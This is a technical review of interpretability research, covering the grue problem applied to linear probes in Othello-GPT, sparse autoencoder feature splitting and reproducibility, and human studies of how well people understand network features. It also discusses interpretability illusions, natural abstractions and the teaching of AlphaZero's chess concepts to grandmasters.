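In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about scientific prediction. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies his argument to deep learning, defines "grue" as green before some time *t* or blue after it. If *t* is in the future, every emerald we have examined so far has been both green and grue. Yet finding more green emeralds seems to support the prediction that later emeralds will be green, but not that they will be grue. Goodman called predicates like "green", which we can extend to new cases, *projectible*.

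Which concept looks simple depends on the vocabulary we start with. "Grue" can seem artificial because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman pointed out that the definition of "green" would also mention a time for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t* or green after it). That person would have to define "green" as grue before *t* or bleen after it.

The Othello concepts have the same structure. In terms of colour, "mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, which sounds as contrived as "grue". In terms of ownership, "black" means mine on black's turns and yours on white's turns. Li and colleagues started from the colour terms people use to describe a board, and the network's concept is more complicated in those terms.

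*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) gives a mathematical version of Goodman's point. For any finite set of observations and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, we can choose a language that gives the hypotheses whatever relative lengths we like. We therefore can't use a preference for the shortest description to choose between these hypotheses until we have chosen a language. Goodman argued that we favour "green" because it is entrenched in our practices, which might be an accident of history.

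Some descriptions are still better than others. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. We can test a probe's concept by checking its predictions on new cases. On black's turns, every black disc is also "mine", so a probe trained only on those turns could have learned either concept, just as past emeralds are both green and grue. On white's turns, the two concepts give different labels. Nanda's probes gave the wrong colour there but the right owner, so ownership was the concept that transferred.

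Transfer tests can only distinguish between descriptions that label the tested cases differently. For example, "mine until next year and yours afterwards" fits all of Nanda's data as well as "mine" does. No experiment can exclude every alternative of this kind, but researchers can choose test data that the plausible alternatives label differently.

The network's design also makes the choice of vocabulary less arbitrary, because it provides a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which words the researcher learned first. In Othello-GPT, the next layer can read ownership from the activations in one step but needs a further step to read colour.

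Agreement between networks is a less reliable guide. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. But *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that structure shared by many models would not show that our terms describe fundamental reality, because many ordinary words might need "grue-like" definitions in more basic terms.

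### One feature or several

Even when several properties are linearly readable, it may be unclear which to count as features. Sparse autoencoders learn a list (or "dictionary") of directions without labels, so the researcher doesn't pick the features directly but still has to decide how long the list should be.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A small autoencoder had one direction for base64 text. A larger one had separate directions for letters, for digits, and for base64 that encodes readable text. This is called *feature splitting*. It changes whether we say that the network has one feature or three, but base64 is no less linearly decodable, because a linear probe could still detect it by adding up the three readings.

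Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 directions. They inserted directions from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some directions added information that the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the 1,536-direction dictionary had a direction for the phrase "make sure" with no close match in the 768-direction dictionary. Other directions covered much the same information as existing ones but divided it differently.

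Some of the new directions were combinations. Suppose a network represents a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary with both directions needs a strength of 1 for each, for a total of 2. A dictionary with a single "blue square" direction of length 1 needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training favours the combination if the dictionary has room for it. With three colours and three shapes, the dictionary would then have nine directions instead of six.

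To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. This second autoencoder split a direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people and words starting with a capital E. It explained only 55% of the variance in the first autoencoder's directions, so the breakdown is incomplete. Still, the fact that one dictionary gives "Einstein" a direction is weak evidence that it is a basic unit.

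### Whether the dictionaries agree

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting values. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, though shared features were easier to interpret on average. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the model truly uses.

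Some of this disagreement may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) simulated 80 features with directions spread through the space and 20 with directions in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but each of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The autoencoders recovered the plane much more consistently than the individual directions within it.

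Too little training can also make dictionaries differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 that had less training with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final level after 5 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stopped changing.

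Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that there is a right list of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that no other list can then describe the activations exactly with fewer than *K* features at a time. A list with fewer features in total would need at least 2*K* at a time for some inputs.

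The theorem's "varied" condition requires the strengths of the features to vary independently. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the blue square example, where a combined direction needs one active feature instead of two. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 2, the activation no longer lies along the combined direction, so "blue square" cannot reconstruct it alone. A combined direction needs fewer active features when the features occur in fixed proportions, as they might if both are either present or absent.

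Peng and colleagues also predicted that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features of smaller ones, and tested this on two models that turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 directions had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then came back. For example, a feature for words starting with "a" was harder to find in medium-sized dictionaries than in small or very large ones. This problem went away when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, so some feature splitting may come from setting that limit too low.

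These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Peng and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match and studied different models. They are good evidence that many units do not depend on dictionary size, but nearly a third of the directions in the smaller dictionaries did not persist. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Detecting base64 text may require only the broad feature, while studying how a model decodes it may require the separate features for letters and digits.

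## How well do people understand the features that are found?

Researchers have to work out what the directions in any dictionary mean, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. They can measure how well people do this by asking them to make predictions about a feature. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) define a feature by whether people can discern it in such experiments.

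### Matching units to a list of concepts

An early method relied on labels that people had already made. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with most labels marking the exact pixels. For each unit of an image classifier, they found the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the areas labelled with each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

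This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of the units passed, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. It adds that the method does not test whether the network uses a unit for its concept. However, the score penalises units for being selective. A unit that responds only inside a concept's region, but covers just a tenth of it, scores only 0.1.

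Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels described the pictures that activated each unit most. They used only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the automatic labels could come only from a fixed list, which had few words for simple colours and textures.

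Network Dissection reports an experiment that randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%, although the rotation left every concept exactly as linearly decodable as before. Whether people can make sense of a layer's individual units therefore depends on more than what a linear probe can read from the layer.

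### Directions built from a person's examples

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user supplies the concept. To study stripes, for example, the user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear probe to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The probe's direction is called a concept activation vector. The method, TCAV, computes the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along this direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

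Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and kept a concept only if the share differed reliably from one half. This guards against meaningless directions, but a direction that passes may still not match what the user had in mind. When they trained a direction on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes.

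The direction also depends heavily on where the examples come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two collections of labelled pictures to build two directions for each of 32 concepts in the same network. The probes worked well on both collections, but the average cosine between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1. One likely reason is that the concepts appear alongside different things in each collection. Dogs, for instance, were in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. This matters because, as the examples of "cat" and "happy" showed, a probe's direction depends partly on which other signals it has to cancel.

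*Network Dissection* had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units separately with each collection, and 60 of them received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other.

### How many concepts people can handle

Explanations built from familiar concepts can still overwhelm people. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed pictures of scenes to 125 participants in four groups. Three groups ticked the concepts present in each picture from a list of 8, 16 or 32, then used a formula based on those concepts to guess which of four scenes the network had chosen. The fourth group made the same guess from example pictures for each scene.

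| Explanation | Concepts recognised (%) | Network's choice guessed (%) | Median time per picture (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

People took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts that were present. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. They base that figure mainly on participants' preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Participants' accuracy at guessing the network's choice barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts, so these results don't show a sharp limit. The lists were hardly more useful than examples, which people could use much faster.

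The concepts were also often harder to detect in a network than the scenes they were supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, but linear probes detected each of these less reliably than the network recognised bathrooms. It is therefore doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first finding those objects.

### Choosing the picture that activates a unit

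*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested people's understanding of a unit without giving them a list of concepts. Participants saw images that activated a unit of GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, people who knew about such networks did no better than people who did not.

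*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every model, and none of the newer or larger models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most extreme in a large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but this told them much less about how the unit responds to other pictures.

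Another problem is that people can pass this test without understanding the unit, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no clue to what it detects. Participants still scored 60.0% for the classifier ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still see the pictures that activated the unit least and rule out the choice that resembled them.

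Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26 or 27 points above its own. But subtraction is only one way to correct for the shortcut. Suppose that people who understand a unit always answer correctly and everyone else scores at the baseline. The share who understand is then

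(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which is 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. On either correction, ResNet-50's original lead of three points is not evidence that its units are easier to understand.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with captions. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model. For each of 559 varied pictures, they then selected the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's decision.

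For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in each photograph. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed checks on attention and understanding.

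To score a click, let *p* be the share of the picture that is cooler on the heatmap than the clicked point, and *q* the share that is cooler than average. If the clicked point is hotter than average, the score is

0.5 + 0.5 (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

For example, if 80% of the picture is cooler than average and the click lands on a point hotter than 90% of the picture, the score is 0.75. A similar formula gives clicks on points cooler than average a score between 0 and 0.5.

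The descriptions have two scores. CLIP, used here as a measuring tool, compared each description with the most active parts of the nine photographs, where a description of the wrong feature would score about 0.19. A language model also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The last three rows of the table come from a shorter report on the clicking task, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

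| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score (× 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit between description and photographs | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
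| Accuracy at naming objects (%) | 78.2 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| Match with people's broad similarity judgements (%) | 47.5 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 50.7 | 40.8 |
| Match with people's fine similarity judgements (%) | 85.2 | 83.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 85.1 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of any foundation model of the same size. The advantage of training on labels is less clear for the smaller ViT-S, whose click score was about the same as those of DINOv3 and CLIP. The study's design may also favour the supervised models, which were trained to sort pictures into named categories, because Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for naming objects.

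Every feature in the experiment was a direction from the same kind of linear decomposition, and a linear classifier relied on it. The typical click score still ranged from 71 to 86 across models, so a linear classifier can rely on a direction that people don't easily understand. A more accurate decomposition did not make the features easier to understand either. SigLIP's autoencoder reconstructed 90% of the variance in its activations and ViT-B's only 72%, but people understood ViT-B's features much better.

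Colin and colleagues also retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. The features that reappeared were no easier to locate, and counting only those features changed each model's click score by at most 3.3 points. Paulo and Belrose had found that such features were easier to interpret in language models, so the result may depend on the model or the test.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. A researcher who feels sure of a feature's meaning after looking at its top pictures is in much the same position, so that interpretation needs to be tested on new pictures.

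### What the better understood models had in common

The best predictor of understanding was *locality*, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the picture. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with the fit of the descriptions and 0.82 with their similarity. People can easily identify what a feature responds to when it is active only on a turtle's shell, but they have to guess what the active areas have in common when it is active across half the scene.

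Random clicks score lower on concentrated features than on diffuse ones, so guessing does not explain this. Colin and colleagues describe a click score of 0.5 as chance level, but random clicks would average 0.5 only if half of the picture were hotter than average. In the example where 80% of the picture is cooler than average, they would average 0.35.

However, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how localised an individual unit's activity was and how well people understood it. They studied single units instead of autoencoder features and used the older task, which may have hidden the effect. Some other property that matters more may also vary with locality across these six models.

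The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories. In the tests behind the last two rows of the table, people and models picked the odd one out of three pictures. Broad judgements compare very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine ones compare things that look alike. Matching people's broad judgements correlated with the click score at 0.84, while matching their fine judgements correlated at −0.41, which was not statistically significant. A second set of broad judgements gave a correlation of 0.71, also not significant. People may find it easier to recognise what a feature's top pictures share if the model groups things into roughly the categories they use themselves.

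A model's accuracy did not significantly predict how well people understood its features. The click score's correlation was −0.48 with accuracy at naming objects and −0.54 with accuracy at marking out objects and surfaces pixel by pixel. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.81 to be significant, so their data cannot exclude a moderate trade-off. DINOv3 is encouraging because it was among the most accurate models and its features were much easier to locate than DINOv2's. Its training explicitly promoted local features.

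### Labels that change with the text

Most of these methods explain a feature through the inputs that activate it most, so the explanation depends on which inputs the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron can seem to have entirely different meanings in different sets of text. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT's last layer asked about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, the sentences that most activated it began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

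Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, those that scored highest along a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

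Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest ones along any direction tend to come from the same cluster and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of activation space, so the top sentences in each come from a different cluster. A pattern among the top sentences can therefore reflect which cluster lies furthest along a direction, even if the direction has no single meaning. The researchers did find some directions along which a word became steadily more or less frequent, but often in only one collection.

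The result for random directions seems to conflict with *Network Dissection*, where rotating the space destroyed most of the detectors. The results may differ because AlexNet applies a nonlinear step to each unit separately, which makes its units special in a way that the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are not. The standards also differed, since Bau and colleagues required a unit to match a labelled concept across a whole collection of pictures, while Bolukbasi and colleagues required only a pattern among ten sentences.

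*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next word, a role that is less likely to vary with context. It also draws its examples from The Pile, a varied collection of texts, and reports examples from at least two parts of The Pile for each neuron. However, the paper concedes that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text, and it did not examine weaker activations.

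### Convincing labels for random networks

An accurate label also doesn't by itself show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A separate language model labeled 100 features per autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones on which the feature was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network.

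As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the network a new random vector every time a word appeared. The labels then worked no better than chance. This suggests that the random networks' features were interpretable because the networks preserved information about which word was present. A feature that is active only on "serendipitous" is easy to label, whether or not the network was trained.

The features supported this explanation. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while in the trained network they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as more abstract features would. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that an average label score can miss the difference between trained and random networks, not that autoencoders find nothing more in the trained ones.

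Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their own smallest models. They cite a chess study, too, in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a specific idea, so even a random network's features can look meaningful. But important patterns in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to any single move.

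The autoencoder can also be partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model Gemma 2 intact but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version they fixed its output directions at random values, in another they let each direction move only until its cosine with its starting value fell to 0.8, and in a third they fixed the directions that determine when each feature is active. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

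This is a serious warning about the score, but two of these versions are less random than they sound. People and language models label a feature by when it is active, and the versions with fixed or nearly fixed output directions could still learn when to activate each feature. The cosine limit of 0.8 also lets the nearly fixed directions move considerably. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but it can turn enough within this limit to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature.

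## Can a network have features for which people lack concepts?

When people fail to recognise what a feature responds to, they may only need better examples. Or they may lack the concept, in which case more pictures or a longer list of labels might not help.

### Shared, learnable and alien concepts

In a 2022 talk, Been Kim, who led the work on concept activation vectors, pictured human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the same picture in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. People and machines share the concepts in the overlap, and each has some that the other lacks. The concepts only machines have fall into two groups, those that people could learn with effort and alien concepts, which nobody could adequately translate into human terms.

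Learnable concepts become shared ones when people learn them. Hewitt and colleagues call some chess concepts that grandmasters learned from a machine "alien, but learnable", which is a weaker sense of "alien". A concept isn't alien in the stronger sense just because it is unfamiliar. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that someone who has never heard of a mermaid can understand the idea by combining "human" and "fish".

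Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that human and machine concepts overlap as neatly as the picture suggests. They expect that even a shared concept, such as sentiment, would differ between people and machines on close inspection.

### Why networks might share our concepts

Language models learn mostly from text in which people describe the world using human concepts. For this reason, even Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that models may have alien concepts, expect a large overlap between model and human concepts.

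AlphaZero is a more surprising case because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between the network's internal representations and human chess concepts, none of which were in the network when training began. The rules of chess alone seem to make some of these concepts useful.

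John Wentworth proposed a general reason for this in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first part of the *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that matters far away from the system. For example, a gas has many molecules, but a few quantities such as its energy and volume are enough for most predictions about it. The second part is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people normally use.

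In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which two agents' concepts are translatable. If a bent coin is flipped in two long series, its bias can be worked out almost exactly from either series, and once the bias is known, one series gives no further information about the other. A hidden variable with both properties is called a *natural latent*.

Now suppose that a second agent makes the same predictions about the flips, but uses some other variable to explain everything the two series have in common. Once we fix the value of that variable, the two series are independent. Yet each series still determines the bias, and two independent series can both determine the same quantity only if it does not vary. Fixing the second agent's variable therefore fixes the bias too, so there is a translation from that variable to the bias. (With a finite number of flips, all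 of this holds approximately.)

This guarantee covers only the parts of the world where a natural latent exists. The agents still have to work out which of each other's words refer to which variables.

Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that all human concepts are natural in this way. One thought that "tree" probably depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" also depends on human instincts and history. Another noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may lack other natural abstractions that a more capable machine would find. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that minds can use different abstractions, since a tribe near the equator may never need the concept of snow, but argued that natural abstractions are distinct enough that two minds will not have slightly different versions of the same one. The hypothesis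 therefore allows machine concepts that people lack, but suggests that people could learn them.

### Whether models are converging

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, according to which networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this by giving pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For one measure, they listed the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in the vision model and of its caption in the language model, then counted how many appeared on both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

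Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence was an effect of model size. Measures that use all the distances at once give higher scores to wider layers, even when the activations are unrelated. Deeper models also have an advantage, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best match. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold *t* that shuffled captions rarely exceed:

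calibrated score = (observed score − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

with negative values set to zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pictures with captions. The correlation between the language model's capability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Chance hardly affects that measure, since two random sets of ten neighbours out of 1,023 would overlap by only about 1%, however wide the layers are. They concluded that models increasingly match in which things they represent as similar, but not in how far apart they represent things.

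Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can hide overall similarity. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.30 when shuffled captions would reach 0.05, and another scores 0.42 when shuffled captions would reach 0.40. The first pair is much further above chance, with a calibrated score of 0.26. But the second pair is the best match because its raw score is higher, and its calibrated score is only 0.03. When Shi and colleagues compared models at a fixed layer instead, the calibrated scores still rose with the size of the language model, at both middle and final layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

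Even complete convergence between models would not show that they share concepts with people. As Pierucci and colleagues note, two networks could converge on a distinction that people have no description for. Vision and language models may also agree because people choose what to photograph and write about, so both kinds of model learn from a human view of the world. That explanation gives a reason to expect a large overlap between these models' features and human concepts, but no reason to expect the same from a network trained on protein structures or the readings of an electronic nose.

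### Patterns that people do not notice

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that networks use distinctions people do not make. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a trained classifier gave the wrong answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They labelled each altered photograph with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels looked like mistakes to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs much better than chance.

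The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict what is in a photograph. Networks use these patterns, so the patterns are machine concepts, and people don't have them.

It is less clear that people lack the concepts to understand these patterns. They may miss the patterns because of the limits of their eyesight, just as they cannot see infrared light but can understand what an infrared camera shows. Nobody has yet described the patterns well enough for a person to recognise them in a new photograph, but such a description may still be possible.

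### How researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find machine concepts in chess and teach them to people. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where a stronger and a weaker version of the program chose different moves. The stronger version had probably learned something relevant to these positions that the weaker one had not.

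AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the preference and that the network encodes it as a direction. They looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

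at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and *z*⁻ is the activation on a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. This method requires no human labels, but it can find only concepts that a linear readout would detect.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), tested similar vectors on concepts people already have. On new positions, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 76% of the time for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. Adding the vector for a known strategic theme to the activations could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so the network uses some of these directions.

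Schut and colleagues then filtered the new concepts in two ways. First, they kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker network. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

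The second filter tested for novelty. They recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of human directions, however many were used. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), and activations from human games vary only along the first axis, while those from AlphaZero's games vary along both. The human directions can reconstruct only (0.6, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64, while AlphaZero's directions leave no error. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

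Activations from AlphaZero's games gave some reason to expect new concepts. At the main layer studied, they spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. But the novelty filter compares only the games that people and AlphaZero play, so it might count an idea as new when a grandmaster already understands it but rarely sees it come up against human opponents.

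### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part in Schut and colleagues' study, all current or former world champions in some form of chess: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

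| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The statistical evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

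It's also unclear what caused the gain. Seeing AlphaZero's lines may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. They controlled for general improvement in the student network by training it on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar control for the grandmasters would have been a test on new puzzles unrelated to the concepts they had studied.

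One concept shows what the players may have learned. In its first puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn from in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, and later solved two of four new ones.

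Another concept involved playing for space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one, and Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned the concept.

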